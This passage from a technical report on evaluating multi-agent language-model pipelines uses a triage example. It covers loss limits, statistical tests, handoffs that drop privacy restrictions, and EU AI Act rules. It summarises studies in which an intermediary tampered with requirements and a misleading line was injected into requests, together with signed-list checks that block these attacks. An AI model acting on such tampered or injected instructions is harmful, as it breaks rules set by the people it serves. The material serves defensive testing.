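The people who judged the harm of each error can also set a *maximum loss*, the largest share of affected patients for whom the pipeline may lose a distinction. Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a year whose level depends on how quickly their headache began. If clinicians would accept sending at most two of them to the wrong queue, the maximum loss is 1%. Another 5,000 patients belong at level 4 instead of level 5 because they need stitches. Placing them at level 5 does little harm, so the clinicians might accept 500 errors, or 10%.

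A yearly limit on total errors works badly for rare conditions. If only four patients a year depended on a distinction, a limit of two errors would allow the pipeline to get half of their cases wrong. Clinicians should therefore also set the highest acceptable risk for any one of these patients, and apply whichever limit is stricter.

By the rule of three, supporting a 1% limit takes about 300 pairs with no losses, and supporting a 10% limit takes about 30. The pipeline has to meet each limit separately, because total errors can fall while under-triage rises, as happened when Qwen2.5-7B summarised children's triage notes.

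### Comparing with the passthrough control

A limit on losses protects patients, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator is at fault, because a decider can fail even when the handoff is perfect. A second criterion can limit the gap between how many pairs the passthrough control separates and how many the normal pipeline separates. In the invented triage evaluation, the control separated 279 of 300 pairs and the normal pipeline separated 210, a gap of 69. The table breaks down this gap by which fact changed, with 100 pairs for each fact.

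| Changed fact | Only passthrough separates the pair | Only the normal pipeline does | Difference | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital sign | 3 | 1 | 2 points | 5.3 points |
| Onset | 30 | 2 | 28 points | 36.1 points |
| Blood thinner | 42 | 3 | 39 points | 48.0 points |

Suppose the hospital allows a difference of at most 5 points for each fact. Onset and blood thinners clearly fail. For vital signs, the estimate of 2 points passes, but its standard error is

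√(3 + 1 − (3 − 1)²/100) / 100 = 2.0 percentage points,

so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 2 + 1.645 × 2.0 = 5.3 points. The evaluator therefore fails on vital signs as well. This doesn't prove that it loses too many of them, only that the test cannot rule it out. (With just four changed pairs, the formula is approximate, and an exact method would be better.)

With the same rates in 120 pairs, the upper limit would fall just below 5 points. But the tester should not add 20 pairs and check the result again, because every extra check gives a faulty pipeline another chance to pass. The tester should fix the number of pairs in advance, or start again with a new and larger set.

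*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a digital signature to a list of requirements would change how many tasks a group of agents completed correctly. The researchers decided beforehand to treat a change of up to 5 points either way as equivalent. With Qwen3-8B, the agents completed two more of the 48 tasks without the signature, a difference of 4.2 points. The 90% interval ran from −4.2 to 12.5, so the researchers did not conclude that the signature was harmless. With gpt-oss-20b, the difference was zero, but the interval of −5.6 to 5.6 still extended beyond the 5-point limit.

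With gemma-4-12b, the results did not change on any of the 36 tasks. Resampling these identical results gave an interval from 0 to 0, and the study reported equivalence. That pass is weaker than it looks, because seeing no change in 36 tasks is also compatible with a signature that prevents correct completion of up to 8% of tasks, which is more than the margin allows.

### Many distinctions and many versions

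Suppose a specification contains 20 distinctions, and a pipeline must pass a test of the limit for each one. The tester doesn't need to correct for the number of tests to avoid approving a bad pipeline, because a pipeline that truly exceeds one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, whatever happens on the other 19. But a good pipeline may well fail one of the 20 tests by chance unless each test has plenty of cases.

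Searching many distinctions for losses raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester compares 20 distinctions with the passthrough control at the 5% level and the evaluator harms none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. *Holm's method* corrects for this. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Chen and colleagues used this method for their main hypotheses.

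The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tries 20 prompts and keeps one that passes. If all 20 are faulty and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is again a 64% chance that at least one will, so the chosen prompt must also pass on new cases.

### Facts survive short handoffs better than restrictions

If a stage fails, one possible repair is to give critical information its own field. *Facts Without Rules* has the most direct evidence on this. Its 36 invented workplace conversations contain facts that the next agent needs, private details, and restrictions on sharing those details. In one, an appointment with an immigration lawyer must not appear in the final note. A model wrote a handoff, and another model scored each fact and restriction 1 if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened, and 0 if absent.

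| Model | Facts, no strict limit | Facts, 40 words | Facts, 25 words | Restrictions, no strict limit | Restrictions, 40 words | Restrictions, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek and Qwen lost restrictions under a 40-word limit, even though the original conversations averaged 29 words and the limit left room to copy a typical one in full. The loss was worse on 493 records from PrivacyLens, a benchmark by other researchers, where short free-text handoffs scored 0.28 on restrictions and 0.95 on facts.

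The researchers suspected that models drop restrictions because they treat them as background. They relabelled the restrictions from "context" to "instructions", but this changed the scores by at most about 0.07, sometimes for the worse.

#### Explicit and vague restrictions

The researchers then gave the next agent a private fact with restrictions of different strengths. Each figure is the number of outputs, out of 48, that revealed the fact in its original words or a listed equivalent.

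| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| It "is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose" it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The drop is largest when the wording tells the agent what not to do, even politely. An assessment that says to "take care with this patient" would probably protect the woman in Note A much less than one that says a doctor must see her first.

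Phrase matching misses some leaks. Adding a model-based check for paraphrases and hints raised GPT-5-mini's leak count for "is confidential" from 2 to 8, although the large drop after "use discretion" remained.

#### Correct and incorrect fields

In the last experiment, every fact in the handoff had a field listing who could receive it. When the researchers filled in this *allowlist* from the known answers, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek each leaked in 0 of 48 outputs, and Qwen leaked in 4. After the researchers reversed the permissions, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48, DeepSeek in 38 and Qwen in 35, about as many as with no restriction. With only 5% of the permissions wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in 2 outputs and DeepSeek in 3. With 30% wrong, they leaked in 11 and 15.

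The two zeros don't rule out leaks, because phrase matching can miss paraphrases. In another experiment, a program deleted the forbidden phrases from every handoff, and phrase matching then found no leaks in 288 outputs from each model. A model checking for paraphrases flagged 10.8% of GPT-5-mini's outputs and 13.5% of DeepSeek's, though some of the text it flagged was harmless. The 48 outputs also come from only 12 conversations. If each conversation counts as one case, finding zero leaks is compatible with a leak rate of 22%.

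### When a model fills in the fields

The allowlist experiment shows the effect of correct fields, but in a working pipeline an agent usually has to fill them in. Chen and colleagues tested this in November 2026. One agent read a request on a subject such as access rights or payments. The request contained two mandatory requirements, some preferences and a withdrawn draft rule. The agent then wrote a handoff for two workers and a *merger*. The workers proposed settings, and the merger combined them into an action.

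Some handoffs were free text or JSON. Others were a list of rules, each with an exact quotation from the request and a version that a program could check. If the merger's decision broke a rule, the merger had one chance to correct it. If that failed, the system took no action. The first three columns show results for Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks without an attack. The last column shows results when an intermediary rewrote a requirement on its way to the other agents.

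| Handoff | Action broke a requirement | Correct action | No action | Action broke a requirement after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| JSON | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% | 91.7% |
| JSON, checked by a language model | 18.8% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 52.1% |
| Rule list, checked by a program | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Signed rule list, checked by a program | 14.6% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 0% |
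| Signed list of the correct rules | 0% | 60.4% | 39.6% | 0% |

JSON did little better than free text, so structure alone is a weak repair. The program's check greatly reduced forbidden actions, mostly by preventing action rather than by increasing the number of correct decisions. The signature mattered only when someone tampered with the list, and then the system refused to act in 97.9% of runs.

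In 61 runs where the merger's first decision broke a requirement, the program also caught more of the violations (78.7%) than a language model with the same information (59.0%). Averaged over all conditions, the unsigned rule list used 18% more tokens than plain JSON, and having a language model check the JSON used 51% more.

The remaining forbidden actions came from errors in the list (last row of the table). In each task, the researchers targeted one of the two requirements in their attacks. Even without an attack, Qwen3-8B stated that requirement correctly in only 80.9% of its lists and often turned preferences into mandatory rules. For better models, these errors outweighed the benefit of the signed list. Without an attack, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 2.8% of tasks with JSON and 11.1% with the signed list, and its correct actions fell from 97.2% to 63.9%. In 8 of 36 tasks it produced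 no usable list. For gemma-4-12b, violations rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. The researchers did not test whether these increases could be due to chance.

A corrupted list can also carry a valid signature. When the researchers added one misleading line to the request before the first agent read it, the rate of actions that broke a requirement rose to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 97.2% for gemma-4-12b, all with signed lists. A program that compared the list with the request before signing blocked all of these actions, mainly by finding sentences in the request that contained words like "must" but weren't covered by any item on the list. It also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of ordinary requests, respectively. Its word lists drew on the wording of the attacks, so it would probably catch fewer attacks written by someone else.

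A similar program in a triage pipeline could search the original note for obligations and drug names, and hold back any assessment that omits them. The study's rules covered whole-number settings, however, and a program can't check a judgment such as "her usual migraine can wait" in the same way.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Let the decider read the original | Ao and colleagues' reviewer solved all eight problems with the source records and five without | Longer inputs, and more agents with access to private records |
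| Remove the stage | The passthrough control and the run without the stage test this directly | Loses anything useful the stage did |
| Put critical facts in typed fields | No leaks by two models with a correct allowlist, but 44 and 38 in 48 outputs with a reversed one | Somebody must choose the fields, and a wrong entry can be as harmful as a missing one |
| Ask for the evidence that separates neighbouring levels | Weak, because the effect of instructions varies between models | Slightly longer assessments |
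| Send the case to a person | Prevents some wrong actions, at the price of many refusals in Chen and colleagues' study | Staff time and delay |

Letting the decider see the source is not always enough. In *Facts Without Rules*, agents that read the original conversation, which included an explicit restriction, revealed the private fact in 20 of 48 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek. Agents that received a handoff with an explicit restriction revealed it in 2 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 1 with DeepSeek. The restriction may not have been prominent enough in the original conversation.

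Handoff instructions are easy to add but don't reliably prevent leaks. GPT-5-mini leaked in 8 of 48 outputs after ordinary free-text handoffs and in 10 after handoffs whose writer was told to preserve restrictions. For DeepSeek, the counts were 9 and 10. Telling the writer to keep the handoff minimal eliminated DeepSeek's leaks but left GPT-5-mini's at 8.

The obvious first repair for the triage pipeline is to remove the evaluator. This requires no new component, and the passthrough run suggests that the decider would separate 93% of the pairs without the evaluator's rewriting. If the evaluator has to stay, perhaps because nurses read its assessments, a program can copy the onset and medicines from the original note into fixed fields. In the invented evaluation, this raised the share of pairs the decider separated to 92%.

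Asking the evaluator for evidence can supplement the fields. The instruction might be: "Quote the finding that puts this patient at level 2 instead of level 3, or write 'not recorded'." A program can check that the quotation appears in the note, but a real quotation can still be irrelevant. In Chen and colleagues' study, most of the remaining errors were accurate quotations assigned the wrong status, such as a preference treated as a requirement.

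Referring cases to a person works best when that person can find the missing fact. A nurse can ask the patient when the headache reached full strength, but a nurse who receives only the vague assessment has no more information than the decider. Referrals also need their own limit, because a useless pipeline could avoid ever putting a patient at the wrong level by sending every patient to a nurse.

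### Objections to testing each stage

Summaries harm patients only through the decisions they affect, so final outcomes should determine which losses deserve a limit. A loss doesn't always lead to harm. After summaries dropped an instruction to wait, agents still deleted nothing in 47 of 75 email sessions. But final outcomes can also improve because agents have lost more information. *Facts Without Rules* also tested chains of three handoffs in which each agent recalled only part of the previous message. From the first handoff to the third, the score for restrictions fell by 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek. Leaks sometimes became rarer because later agents had lost the private fact as well as the restriction. Improving the agents' memory for facts could then bring the leaks back.

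A summary is meant to leave things out, and the specification lists only what must survive. Keeping a few required details need not make the summary much longer, since "full strength within a minute" is five words.

The number of model calls is a more serious objection. Running 300 pairs through three agents takes 1,800 calls. The passthrough run and the run with the restored field can reuse saved reports and assessments, so each adds 600 calls. The reader adds another 1,800. This brings the total to 4,800, about 2.7 times as many as a test of final outputs alone, and the total grows in proportion to the number of stages. Clinicians also have to confirm 600 triage levels, but a test of final outputs on the same pairs needs that too.

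A tester can save money by running the passthrough comparison first and using the reader only if the comparison shows a loss. Reusing answers to identical requests also helps. Chen and colleagues' runs with JSON handoffs averaged 4.2 model calls, but reusing answers reduced the number they had to make to 1.06.

Designers may also optimise the metric. Deleting forbidden phrases, for example, produced a perfect score on phrase matching while paraphrased leaks remained. A triage developer could similarly have the evaluator list every drug name in the note without stating which ones the patient still takes. The pass criteria should therefore concern decisions on cases the developer has not seen. Keyword counts, embedding distances and reader scores are more useful for finding the fault.

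### When an end-to-end test is enough

Testers can approve a pipeline from its final decisions, without inspecting handoffs, if they use matched pairs, report each distinction separately and have enough cases to support every limit. For low-stakes work, such as sorting film reviews by sentiment, overall accuracy may be enough.

Stage tests are worthwhile when the pipeline fails and no one knows why, or when someone besides the decider uses the handoffs. If a nurse reads "probably migraine" on a screen, the phrase can affect the patient's care even when the decider chooses level 2 despite it. Stage tests are also worthwhile when a developer plans to replace the decider but keep the evaluator. Good results with the old decider may not last, because the new one may be worse at compensating for vague assessments.

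### Retesting after a change

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that language models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording. A pipeline that passed last month may therefore fail after someone edits one sentence of the evaluator's instructions. The report adds that in many settings, succeeding consistently over repeated trials matters most.

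Developers also need to retest repairs when they change models. In tests without an attack, Qwen3-8B took fewer forbidden actions with Chen and colleagues' signed rule list than without it, but gpt-oss-20b took more. A hospital that added such a list for a weak model and later switched to a better one could be keeping a component that now does harm.

Testers can save money on retests by reusing saved outputs. If only the decider has changed, they can run it on the stored assessments. A new evaluator can start from the collector's stored reports, but a new collector requires a complete run. The system also needs retesting when the policy or input length limit changes, or when the provider updates the model. Because providers may update models without notice, it makes sense to run a small fixed set of pairs every week. Developers will become familiar with these pairs, so release decisions need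 to be based on different ones.

### The privacy of stored handoffs

Every test described here depends on saved messages, which are private records when they concern real patients. A handoff can also pass details to people and systems with no access to the original. *Facts Without Rules* distinguishes private facts that appear in a handoff from those that reach the final audience. A system can keep private facts out of its final output and still store many of them in its logs.

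Asking agents to document their work can increase leaks. With GPT-5-mini, leaks rose from 10 of 72 outputs under a neutral request to 21 of 72 under a request for an audit trace. With DeepSeek, they rose from 8 to 15. Having a program save the messages that agents already exchange is safer than having an agent write a separate account of them.

Routine tests can use invented notes to avoid the privacy problem. For real cases, a hospital can restrict access to the handoff messages as it does for the patient's record, and delete the messages on a fixed date. The tester can keep results such as "onset lost at the evaluator" for longer, but nobody can replay a failed case after its messages are deleted.

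### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists emergency patient triage as one such use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as another example. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

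Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the level and the metrics. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those within the system. A handoff that loses the warfarin could reasonably count as such an error, but the article does not require tests of individual stages or separate figures for each triage level. A provider could declare an accuracy of 84.1% for the earlier pipeline that put every level 1 patient in the wrong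 queue, though a regulator might not consider that level appropriate.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12) and to allow effective human oversight (Article 14). Neither article mentions messages between agents. A log of inputs and final levels might satisfy a regulator without showing which stage lost a fact. Oversight has the same weakness if the person in charge sees only the final assessment.

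*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. Technical standards may eventually make the article's requirements more specific, and a system that follows the official standards will count as complying with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one such standard for AI systems has appeared, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.
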